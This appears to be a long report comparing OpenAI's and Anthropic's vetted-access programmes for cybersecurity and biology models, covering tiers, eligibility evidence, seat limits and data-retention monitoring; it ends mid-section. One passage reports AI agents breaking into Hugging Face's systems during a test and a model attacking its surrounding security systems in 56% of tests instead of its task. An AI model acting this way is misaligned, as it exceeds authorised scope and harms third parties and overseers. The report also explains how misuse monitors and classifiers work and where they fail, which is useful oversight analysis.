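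Training a model to be permissive does not guarantee that it will be permissive enough. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, yet it failed to complete more than four in ten requests, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a Mac program that gets around the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A red team might use such a program to test whether a company would notice cookies being stolen, while a criminal could use the cookies to enter someone's accounts without a password.

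The test measures willingness, so a high score does not mean that the exploits work. OpenAI's tests of skill gave mixed results:

- GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity.
- Sol did better at finding flaws in a code repository and writing them up. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.
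- Sol also did better on the harder ExploitBench when each model had the standard 300 turns. With 600 turns the gap narrowed.

A Red customer may therefore want Sol for finding and reporting flaws and GPT-5.6-Cyber for proving that they can be exploited. GPT-5.6-Cyber is skilled enough to be useful. OpenAI used it to search the core of a popular operating system and found more than 400 flaws that could give a user extra privileges.

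The completion rate is an even weaker measure of safety. It rises with every request a model carries out, so a model with no safeguards could get a perfect score. A fuller test would also include requests that a model should refuse even from a Red user, such as an attack on a company that has not agreed to it, and measure how often the model refuses them.

Safety also depends on how an agent behaves when its user means no harm. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that, according to two OpenAI employees, the agents had left one another notes about vulnerabilities on a message board they created. OpenAI then built tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted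 an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI built the model on Sol, and its report on the new tests gives no result for it. Whether a model stays within the agreed targets matters to honest customers as much as to OpenAI, because a penetration tester can be liable for damage outside them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newer model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

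### Anthropic's three tiers

Before October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access that covered its Opus models and Sonnet 5. Three tiers replaced it, each covering Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tiers differ in the work that the safeguards permit.

Defense Access is for security operations, responding to break-ins, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, and confirming and ranking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, and developing exploits and other offensive tools. Specialized Access is for the few teams that test critical systems, such as flight operating systems, power grids and transfers between banks, or study the most severe techniques. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, because Anthropic expects most such companies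 to need only Defense Access.

Anthropic bans some acts in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. A Specialized user may therefore look for a way into a power grid's controls but may not use it to cut the power. Anthropic also bans any request with a stated malicious intent, though this rule will not catch users who hide their intent.

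A ban works only if the safeguards enforce it, and they failed to do so when Helton got ransomware from Claude Code. Anthropic warns that the safeguards may also refuse or block approved users on work that their tier allows.

For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity or business and describe their security work. Red Team Access requires evidence that depends on the kind of organisation:

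| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| Company with its own red team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |
| Security or testing firm | One of: a recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities; authority to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams; or an accreditation such as CREST |
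| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two certified testers; and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year |
| Government red team | The team's name, leader and size; the same confirmation about authorised tests; and certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |

Most of this evidence shows an applicant's standing and skill. Its main value is probably that a front company would find it hard to assemble quickly, but a skilled attacker could also have a CVE credit. The best evidence of an authorised purpose is confirmation that someone approves each test in advance. Anthropic lists this confirmation for companies and government teams that test their own systems, but not for testing firms, whose business is attacking other people's systems. Anthropic may cover advance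 approval in the terms that every applicant has to accept.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and must describe what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

### The two programmes compared

| Tier | Permitted work | Strongest models with relaxed safeguards | Who can apply | Main checks | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
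|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Blue | Finding and ranking flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; review of the intended use | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, Red | Advanced authorised testing and controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organisations | Business check; separate eligibility review | None stated | None stated |
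| OpenAI, Red with further approval | As for Red | GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations | Separate approval for the model | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.2 | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; description of the work | None by default; individual approval covers one person | Two days |
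| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations | Evidence of standing, skill and, for some, authorised tests | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical infrastructure; research on the most severe techniques | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations | Proof of authority to test; in-depth review | 25 | None set |

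Blue and Defense Access permit similar work, but Anthropic lets individuals use Mythos 5.2 under Defense Access, while OpenAI relaxes Astra's safeguards only for organisations. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing. Within six months, it was willing to give a stronger Mythos model to individuals with a paid account and a passport. It can do this partly because it decides who can use the model separately from what work they can do with it, so an individual with Mythos 5.2 is still not allowed to develop exploits.

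Anthropic also publishes more than OpenAI does about how to qualify. A rejected testing firm can compare itself with the list of evidence, strengthen its case and apply again after seven days. OpenAI lists general factors, such as identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which two reviewers could easily judge differently. Its form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access* (OpenAI), says that the checks will not prevent all misuse and are an addition to its other safeguards.

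### A freelance bug hunter applies

A bug hunter who tests websites under public bounty programmes and has no employer can apply only for Blue at OpenAI. The eligibility page requires a paid plan and a physical security key before they can start the identity check. They must also be at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak.

If the check succeeds and OpenAI approves the application, the hunter can turn on Daybreak in Codex and use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. Daybreak is off by default, and the standard safeguards apply until the hunter turns it on. OpenAI permits work only on systems that the hunter owns or is explicitly authorised to test, such as those a bounty programme covers.

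A bug bounty hunter who fails the identity check may get another attempt, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Alenezi reports being a certified bug bounty hunter and says the identity check kept failing and starting over. Someone who replied had trouble on Windows and Android but registered easily on an Apple device, so at least some failures seem unrelated to the applicant.

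Another user had Blue for more than a month, then lost it through a technical fault at OpenAI. OpenAI has confirmed that a fault in its verification process removed some people's access, and has apologised. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* recounts how the user reapplied, as OpenAI had asked, and the system found them ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. OpenAI may have had a sound reason for the second decision, but the user cannot find out what it was. Automation lets OpenAI apply the same criteria to thousands of people, as it promised in April, but it also leaves honest applicants stuck when the check is wrong.

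At Anthropic, the same hunter applies for Defense Access as an individual. They need a paid plan or a billed developer account, and must show an original government photo ID and describe their work. A link to a public bounty profile should help, since Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently. It asks applicants to make sure such profiles are visible. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. After approval, access turns on automatically for ordinary paid plans, although subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan have to buy credits to use Mythos.

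Bounty research that a hunter does independently, within a programme's rules, counts as their own work and needs no further approval. Defense Access covers "validation" of vulnerabilities, while exploit development requires Red Team Access, but Anthropic's guide does not define the boundary between the two. This matters to bug hunters because companies often want a working demonstration before they pay a bounty, and building one may go beyond Defense Access.

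Only an organisation can get Red Team Access, so the hunter would have to form a company. A one-person company could in principle qualify with a recent CVE credit in the company's own name. Without that credit or one of the other proofs for established firms, the company would need two certified testers, which one person cannot supply. The company would also have to meet stricter security rules, and Anthropic does not promise to approve every applicant who fits a description on its list.

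### A testing firm applies

Suppose a firm of 20 penetration testers, which other companies hire to attack their systems, wants to join Daybreak. An administrator at the firm submits a form. OpenAI's verification company, Persona, then emails the firm's contact and checks that the business is genuine. OpenAI reviews whether the firm is eligible and suitable, and may approve it for Blue, Red or both. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

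The firm must then switch the access on. One administrator enables it for chosen staff in ChatGPT and Codex, and another may have to enable it separately for the firm's own software. The changes take effect in 10 to 15 minutes. OpenAI advises the firm to start with a small defensive task and to name the person who will review the results.

The firm still can't use Daybreak for its main business, because OpenAI restricts ordinary Daybreak access to a company's internal security work and excludes security services offered to others. For client work, the firm has to join a separate partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the firm expresses interest, OpenAI contacts it if the proposed work is a good fit, the two build and test the service together, and the firm launches it. OpenAI does not promise admission or a timetable. The firm can put the model inside a product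 or have its own trained staff use it on the client's behalf.

The partner programme covers the work such firms do. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that partners can use Red for red teaming and penetration testing, and that only the partner, not the client, gets access to the model itself. The partners it names include specialist testers such as NCC Group and SpecterOps, as well as large consultancies and security vendors. A firm of 20 people might struggle to compete with them for the attention of OpenAI's engineers, who help each partner build its service.

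The firm applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access using an Enterprise or developer account. If it has a CREST accreditation or a recent CVE credit, it submits that. Otherwise it uses the route for smaller firms, whose requirements a team of 20 with certified staff and a year of trading should be able to meet. Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits.

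This firm is small enough to stay within the limit of 75 users, but it can add only people from the team named in its application. In a developer account, every administrator also counts towards the limit. A larger firm that exceeded the limit would lose access in all its workspaces until it removed someone.

Anthropic also requires a further approval for client work, but it states the terms. The testing firm registers its work as a "managed service", explains who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not give the model instructions or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, so even if it met its targets for both approvals, the firm would wait about three weeks before using Claude's relaxed safeguards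 on a client's systems.

Each additional service needs its own approval, and a firm that starts serving clients before getting it can lose all its access. Firms that want to sell a product to clients can apply only if the product is for defensive work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients direct the model themselves.

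## Access programmes for biological research

OpenAI and Anthropic both let security researchers who work alone apply for relaxed cybersecurity safeguards. Biologists who work alone have no such route at OpenAI, which gives its biology models only to organisations and university laboratories. Anthropic's biology programme is newer and reportedly grants access to teams and single projects.

### OpenAI's programmes

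Under the Life Science Research Special Access Program, OpenAI loosens the limits on its general services for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. Their staff get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the system still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing useful work. Institutions must request an application from their OpenAI account representative, which makes applying harder for laboratories that aren't yet customers.

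OpenAI's main offer to biologists is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models it trained for life-science research. At launch in April, only US customers with enterprise contracts could apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute were among the first to work with the model. In June, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, OpenAI opened the programme to organisations in other countries and began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to those without an enterprise account. OpenAI ended the trial phase in September.

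OpenAI's trial-phase application form, *Request access*, lists three conditions. The organisation's research must have a clear public benefit. The organisation must have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who is accountable for safety. It must also give the model only to staff with an approved need, end their access promptly when the need ends, and protect their accounts from theft. The person who submits the form shows a government ID, and OpenAI separately verifies the business and screens it for compliance problems.

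OpenAI checks the applicant and the organisation, and lets the organisation decide which of its scientists to trust. That makes sense where the organisation knows them well. But the most specific conditions concern how well an organisation supervises its staff, and a large drug company would meet those whatever it planned to study. The research itself must have a clear public benefit and a credible use, but these conditions are vague enough that two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a project meets them.

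### Research and Discovery

GPT-Rosalind now has two access tiers, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes along with the other ways to apply:

| Route | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | General models with fewer limits on dual-use subjects |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | The Rosalind 5.5 model with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring |
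| Rosalind Research | Organisations, after a more demanding review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of them, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Free seats, without access through the programming interface |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams anywhere that build defensive tools | GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense, with technical help at launch |

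The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls "frontier biological work". The descriptions overlap, since planning an experiment on a dangerous virus could fall under either. OpenAI decides which tier an organisation qualifies for, and approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research.

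Discovery uses the same 5.5 model as the Research tier, much as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share their weights. Both tiers appeared on OpenAI's price list in October at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with no explanation of how they differed, according to *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Customers therefore have no financial reason to choose Discovery. The tier benefits OpenAI by letting it admit organisations it is less sure of without giving them its least restricted biology model.

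Access to GPT-6 Rosalind Research is narrower still, and even an organisation with Research approval may not get it. When OpenAI provides it to an enterprise customer, the model stays off for the first two weeks unless an administrator turns it on. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes four tests of biological prediction that were not in the June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, including one on how coronaviruses enter human cells. OpenAI used tests of this kind to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, so it evidently wanted to check the new Rosalind model for more than the ability to help novices.

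### What approved users are still refused

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that its general models would refuse. According to the June system card, the model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It should also refuse the same cybersecurity requests as GPT-5.5, including requests for help with malware or stolen credentials, so a laboratory approved for biology gets no additional cybersecurity access.

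OpenAI treats customer vetting as the primary safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It did not give the model the real-time blocking that it uses with its general models. Classifiers still check for signs of misuse, but the review they inform may happen after the user has read the answer.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no blocking classifier, so if a vetted user asks a dangerous question, only the model's own training can stop the answer before the user receives it. The system card does not report how often the model refuses malicious requests. That figure would be useful because a model can unexpectedly stop refusing, as an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did.

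OpenAI had a good reason to take the risk, because a filter sensitive enough to catch a disguised weapons project would probably also interrupt the vaccine and antivenom researchers the model is for. The card also suggests that the model adds little dangerous skill of its own. OpenAI did not specifically train it on virology or on making biological threats. It did worse than GPT-5.5 at troubleshooting virology experiments, though it equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on the other tests of dangerous ability. The additional risk comes mainly from users being able to reach more of that ability.

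Discovery may be safer in this respect, since it has safeguards of its own, but OpenAI's help page does not explain what they block.

### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI also uses GPT-Rosalind to give defenders an advantage, as Anthropic aimed to do in cybersecurity with Project Glasswing. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to fund access for teams that build tools for detecting outbreaks, screening DNA orders, modelling epidemics and similar work. It separately extended access to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions.

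Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, makes software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do instead of how closely it resembles a known pathogen, so it might catch a dangerous design that is not on any list. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help its scientists choose candidate treatments, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which wants to cut the time it takes to develop an epidemic vaccine to 100 days.

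A head start usually helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, but DNA screening is a partial exception. A supplier that improves its screening software can better catch dangerous orders from any of its customers. If OpenAI wants early access to strengthen defences, screening companies are among the most useful organisations it could admit.

### Anthropic's programme

In August, Anthropic confirmed that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions, and that biologists and chemists would have to use Opus models for now. It was setting up a programme with the US government to give life-science professionals access to Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. It did not say how many people had enrolled or what the entry requirements were.

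The same announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions and up to $50,000 in credits for a research project. These offers make Claude cheaper but do not relax its safeguards, so a virologist with a free subscription faces the same blocks as everyone else.

The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September. It reportedly grants standard access to a whole team for a year, and high-risk access to one project for six months with the blocks on life-science requests removed. These terms are unconfirmed.

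Biologists could gain a good deal from the stronger models. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reports a test in which Mythos 5.1 designed 12 molecules to attach to target proteins. Half were hits, compared with the usual 10% to 15% in protein-design projects. With so few molecules, the true hit rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%, but even 20% would beat the usual range if the targets were no easier than normal. Opus 5.5 does even better on protein design without its safeguards, so lifting the blocks may matter more to some biologists than moving to a Mythos model.

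Those blocks also change without notice to the people who apply for exemptions. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) found that the share of harmless biology questions one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November. A laboratory that needed special access in October might have needed it less a month later, though the model still failed to answer about 43% of the harmless questions.

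### Why biology programmes vet institutions and projects

A lone security tester can give a developer better evidence that they can be trusted with access than a lone biologist can, because a record of paid bug reports is evidence of conduct as well as skill. A biologist's publications show competence, but the main worry is misuse. When the possible harm is an epidemic, no individual's record could show that this risk is low enough.

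An institution cannot show that its researchers will not misuse their access, but it can make misuse harder by limiting who has an account, requiring a second person to approve sensitive work, and acting when a colleague raises a concern. If something goes wrong, the developer can also call someone there who can lock the laboratory.

The owner of a computer system can authorise a penetration test, but biological research has no direct equivalent because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. Funders, biosafety committees and regulators come closest to giving that permission, and they generally review a particular project at a particular institution. A developer that relies on their judgement will tend to ask about the institution and project too.

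This reasoning fits a laboratory scientist much better than a computational biologist who works alone on public genomes and never handles a pathogen. The computational biologist does not need a biosafety committee's approval and so has none to show. Someone would still have to carry out the dangerous step in a laboratory, but the developer cannot know who.

A developer can approve either a person or a project. Approving a person gives the developer someone to hold responsible, but that person keeps access if they move from a harmless project to a dangerous one. Approving a project gives the developer a description to compare with later requests, and access can end when the project does. NTI's framework requires a specific project before anyone may download its highest-risk tools, for similar reasons.

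Limiting access to an approved project can hold up honest researchers, because research rarely follows its description. A team studying how a virus enters cells may find something unexpected about how it spreads, and the most useful next question may fall outside the approved project. The team must then wait for a new approval or drop the question. A dishonest team has less trouble because it can write a broad description at the start.

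OpenAI's arrangement falls between the two. OpenAI approves an organisation for a stated use and watches for material changes in that use, but approval for GPT-Rosalind can continue after a particular experiment ends.

### A laboratory that works on Nipah virus

Suppose a US university laboratory has eight researchers, two of whom are developing a vaccine against Nipah virus, which passes from bats to people and often kills those it infects. They want a model to help them design a stable version of one of the virus's surface proteins. They also want it to predict which mutations would let the virus escape the antibodies the vaccine triggers, and an attacker could use those predictions.

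If a university has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, a laboratory there requests access through the university's administrator or OpenAI's account team. Otherwise, the principal investigator (the scientist who leads the laboratory) applies to the Rosalind Academic Plan, which OpenAI announced on 15 October in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Another department's approval does not extend to the laboratory just because both use the same university's email addresses.

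OpenAI then decides what the laboratory qualifies for. Discovery would probably be enough for reading the literature and analysing sequences. The predictions about escape seem closer to Research, although a laboratory could reasonably argue that they are ordinary vaccine work. Since OpenAI hasn't published the boundary between the two, the researchers may not find out which one their work falls under until the model declines to help.

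If the laboratory gets access through the Academic Plan, the principal investigator controls who can use the model. The plan doesn't include the programming interface, so the researchers can't build the model into their own software. They also can't share access with a collaborator at another university, who would need separate approval. Vaccine projects often involve several institutions, so this restriction could be a greater nuisance than any refusal.

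The two Nipah researchers may also find GPT-Rosalind-5.5 disappointing on virology. It should refuse their requests less often than GPT-5.5 does, but virology was slightly outside its area of strength even in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-6 Rosalind Research may be better, if OpenAI offers it to them.

The laboratory could also apply to OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme. OpenAI welcomes academic applicants and has already admitted CEPI to support vaccine development, so a Nipah vaccine project could plausibly qualify. However, the programme is mainly for teams building practical tools, so the laboratory might have to present its work as a method that others could reuse.

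The principal investigator can verify the laboratory with Anthropic as part of an academic institution and add all eight researchers to a free plan. The two Nipah researchers need the Life Sciences Verification Program to get help from Mythos with their protein.

On the reported terms, a standard grant would cover all eight people for a year, or 96 person-months of access. A high-risk grant used only by the two Nipah researchers would cover 12 person-months. If every person-month carried the same chance that somebody misused an account, the high-risk grant would lead to one-eighth as many attempts at misuse, on average. But it would also remove more of the blocks, so it would be safer only if the expected harm from each attempt were less than eight times as high as under the standard grant. That is far from certain with a virus like Nipah, so Anthropic would have good reason to examine the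 project more closely than it examines the team.

Six months is short for a vaccine project, which can easily take years. The researchers might have to apply several times, and a late renewal could interrupt a series of experiments. Still, if the reported terms are right, Anthropic's system suits this laboratory in one way that OpenAI's does not, because the six researchers who never work with Nipah can get a lighter form of access, and applicants face harder questions only about the project that calls for them.

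### Numbers, waiting times and results

The laboratory could not know how long it would wait, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a target time for decisions in its biology programmes. Anthropic does publish target times for two of its cybersecurity tiers. Neither company has published how many organisations have applied to its biology programmes, been admitted or been turned away. OpenAI has named some of its customers, including Novo Nordisk, but a list of well-known customers is little help in predicting how a small laboratory would fare.

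Demand among academics is probably high. OpenAI runs a separate scheme that gives researchers in any field free access to its general models for a year. By August it had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 people, and was putting new applicants on a waiting list, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Applications for GPT-Rosalind must take longer to review because, unlike those for the general scheme, they require a judgement about biological risk.

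Most of the evidence on what approved users gain comes from OpenAI's own benchmarks, which show small differences between GPT-Rosalind and the general model, GPT-5.5. The June version of GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% on a test of medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% on long genomics analyses, against 20.4%. The gap was wider on a test about real laboratory protocols, at 63.2% against 55.8%. Since GPT-5.5 is nearly as good at much of this work, approved users probably benefit more from fewer refusals than from better performance on biology tasks. OpenAI has not published how much less often GPT-Rosalind refuses.

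A more impressive test of the April model used unpublished RNA sequences from an outside company, Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence would do, and around the 84th at designing new ones. Taking the best of ten overstates the model's relative performance unless the experts also had ten tries, and a scientist using it on a new problem may not know which of ten answers is best.

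Results from actual research are scarcer. When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, the partners it quoted described what they intended to test or examine. In its longer plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI expects such partnerships to "help generate evidence" about how AI can strengthen defences. In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described several months of work with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines. Anthropic's scientists took part directly, and the company concluded that Claude still needed to improve. A university laboratory that passes verification gets the model without those scientists, so even clearly successful results from these partnerships would be a generous estimate of what the laboratory could expect.

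## Monitoring and removal after access is granted

A developer vets an applicant once, but the approval may last for a year or more. In that time, thieves may steal the account, new staff may start to use it, and someone who was honest when they applied may turn to crime.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, stole victims' AI access keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even careful vetting of the key's owner by the developer would not have stopped them.

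One attacker in the same group of cases also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a record of accepted bug reports is weaker evidence of good character than it seems, and a developer still has to monitor users who have such a record.

### Conditions attached to access

Anthropic and OpenAI attach conditions to access that deal with different failures:

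| Condition | Example | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Retained records | Anthropic requires them from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, apart from exempt organisations | Misuse that shows only across several sessions or accounts |
| Hardware security keys | OpenAI has required them for individual Daybreak users since 1 September | A thief who has learned a password |
| Short-lived credentials | Anthropic's Defense Access allows only access keys that expire within seven days | A leaked key that keeps working |
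| Network limits | GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list | A thief who uses a key from another computer |
| Seat limits | Anthropic allows 75 users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access | Too many people who could leak or misuse access |
| Bans on resale and sharing | OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or pass it on | Strangers who use a vetted customer's account |
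| Renewal dates | Anthropic's life-science grants reportedly last six months or a year | Staff and projects that have changed since approval |
| Review after the fact | OpenAI checks GPT-Rosalind for misuse without blocking answers in real time | A vetted user who makes harmful requests |

A hardware key is a small device that completes a cryptographic check when its owner logs in. It doesn't work on a fake login page, so a criminal who tricks someone into revealing a password still can't log in. From 15 December, Anthropic will require login methods with this kind of protection for Defense Access.

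Software usually reaches a model through an access key, a string of characters that works without anyone logging in, so the hardware device does not protect the key. If keys had expired after seven days, the ShinyHunters affiliates would have had at most one week of access instead of three, unless they could also steal the replacement key. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. It recommends that the customer's software instead prove its identity and receive a temporary credential.

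Seat limits reduce the chance of a leak, which grows with the number of users. If each approved user had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* users would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 2.5% for 25 users, 7% for 75 and 95% for 3,000.

The last figure is plausible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly kept using the model, though not for attacks, and still had access about two weeks later. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised, because thousands of people at the companies in Project Glasswing probably had access to the model.

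Anthropic has confirmed less than this. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) carries a statement in which the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. A chat group's gaining access wouldn't support Lindner's conclusion that China must already have the model. But if the report is right, a developer has to hold its suppliers to the conditions it sets for customers. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring would have detected such activity.

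Reviewing answers after users receive them avoids interrupting honest users. For this reason, OpenAI removed the filters for Daybreak Blue and relies instead on identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. However, a dishonest user already has the answer by the time the misuse is detected. Late detection is more useful in biology than in cybersecurity, because the user may still need months of laboratory work, which leaves time to intervene if someone can find the laboratory.

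AI agents need faster checks because they act on their own answers. OpenAI strongly encourages, but does not require, Daybreak customers to use a Codex mode that assesses an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out and can block destructive ones.

### The conflict over retained records

Many companies want zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of their requests or the model's answers. Law firms want to protect privileged documents, drug companies their safety reports, and software companies their source code. Automated filters can still check each exchange as it happens, but the developer then discards the content.

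Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this is not enough, because a sophisticated attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* likewise says that requests can look like ordinary research one at a time but like an attack when read together. Since 9 June, Anthropic has therefore kept business customers' exchanges with its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days by default. It already retained the exchanges of ordinary subscribers.

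A single flag is weak evidence when attackers are rare, but a second can add a great deal. If ten in a million users were attackers, and a classifier flagged 95% of their requests and 0.05% of everyone else's, a user who made two requests and had both flagged would be an attacker about 97% of the time, provided the classifier's mistakes were independent.

By the same arithmetic, flags are much weaker evidence against specialists. If all the false alarms fell on 8,500 honest users who work on pathogens, a user with two flags out of two would be an attacker less than one time in four. A simple count of flags would mostly pick out virologists, so records are most useful when a reviewer compares a person's requests with what their job would lead them to ask.

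Both companies have since offered ways to look for patterns without keeping readable records themselves:

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who can read flagged content | Who receives the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | The developer, usually for 30 days | The developer's reviewers | The developer |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud storage | The customer | The customer |
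| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The customer | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI |

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, without any Anthropic employee having to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now have its own staff review the alerts. This works well against a thief or a rogue employee, whom the company also wants to catch, but not if management is behind the misuse or the rogue employee reads the alerts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what happens when a customer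 ignores an alert.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that is stronger on this point. When the software detects a risk, it sends OpenAI a limited signal, which OpenAI can use to restrict the customer. But OpenAI's staff cannot read the exchange, so they may have to either act on little more than a label or ask the suspected customer for evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August.

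If OpenAI suspects severe misuse, it can withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models, then keep and read the content its classifiers flag. It must first give the customer written notice, which is fair to honest customers but also gives dishonest ones a chance to stop or go elsewhere.

Anthropic has made a bigger concession by promising eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. It had introduced the 30-day rule because it considered zero retention unsafe for such models. Organisations with an exemption can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program without retention for internal work, so they can have relaxed cyber safeguards and no stored records. They are currently the only organisations that can join the programme on Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock does not support the human review of flags that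 Anthropic requires for everyone else.

These customers are probably large companies that Anthropic knows well, but their credentials can still be stolen. OpenAI closes this gap for GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, by requiring customers with zero retention to set up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes a narrower compromise, in which a company can keep records for one workspace while the rest of its work stays under zero retention.

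### The suspected bioweapons cases

The five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September illustrate what a developer can and can't learn from behaviour.

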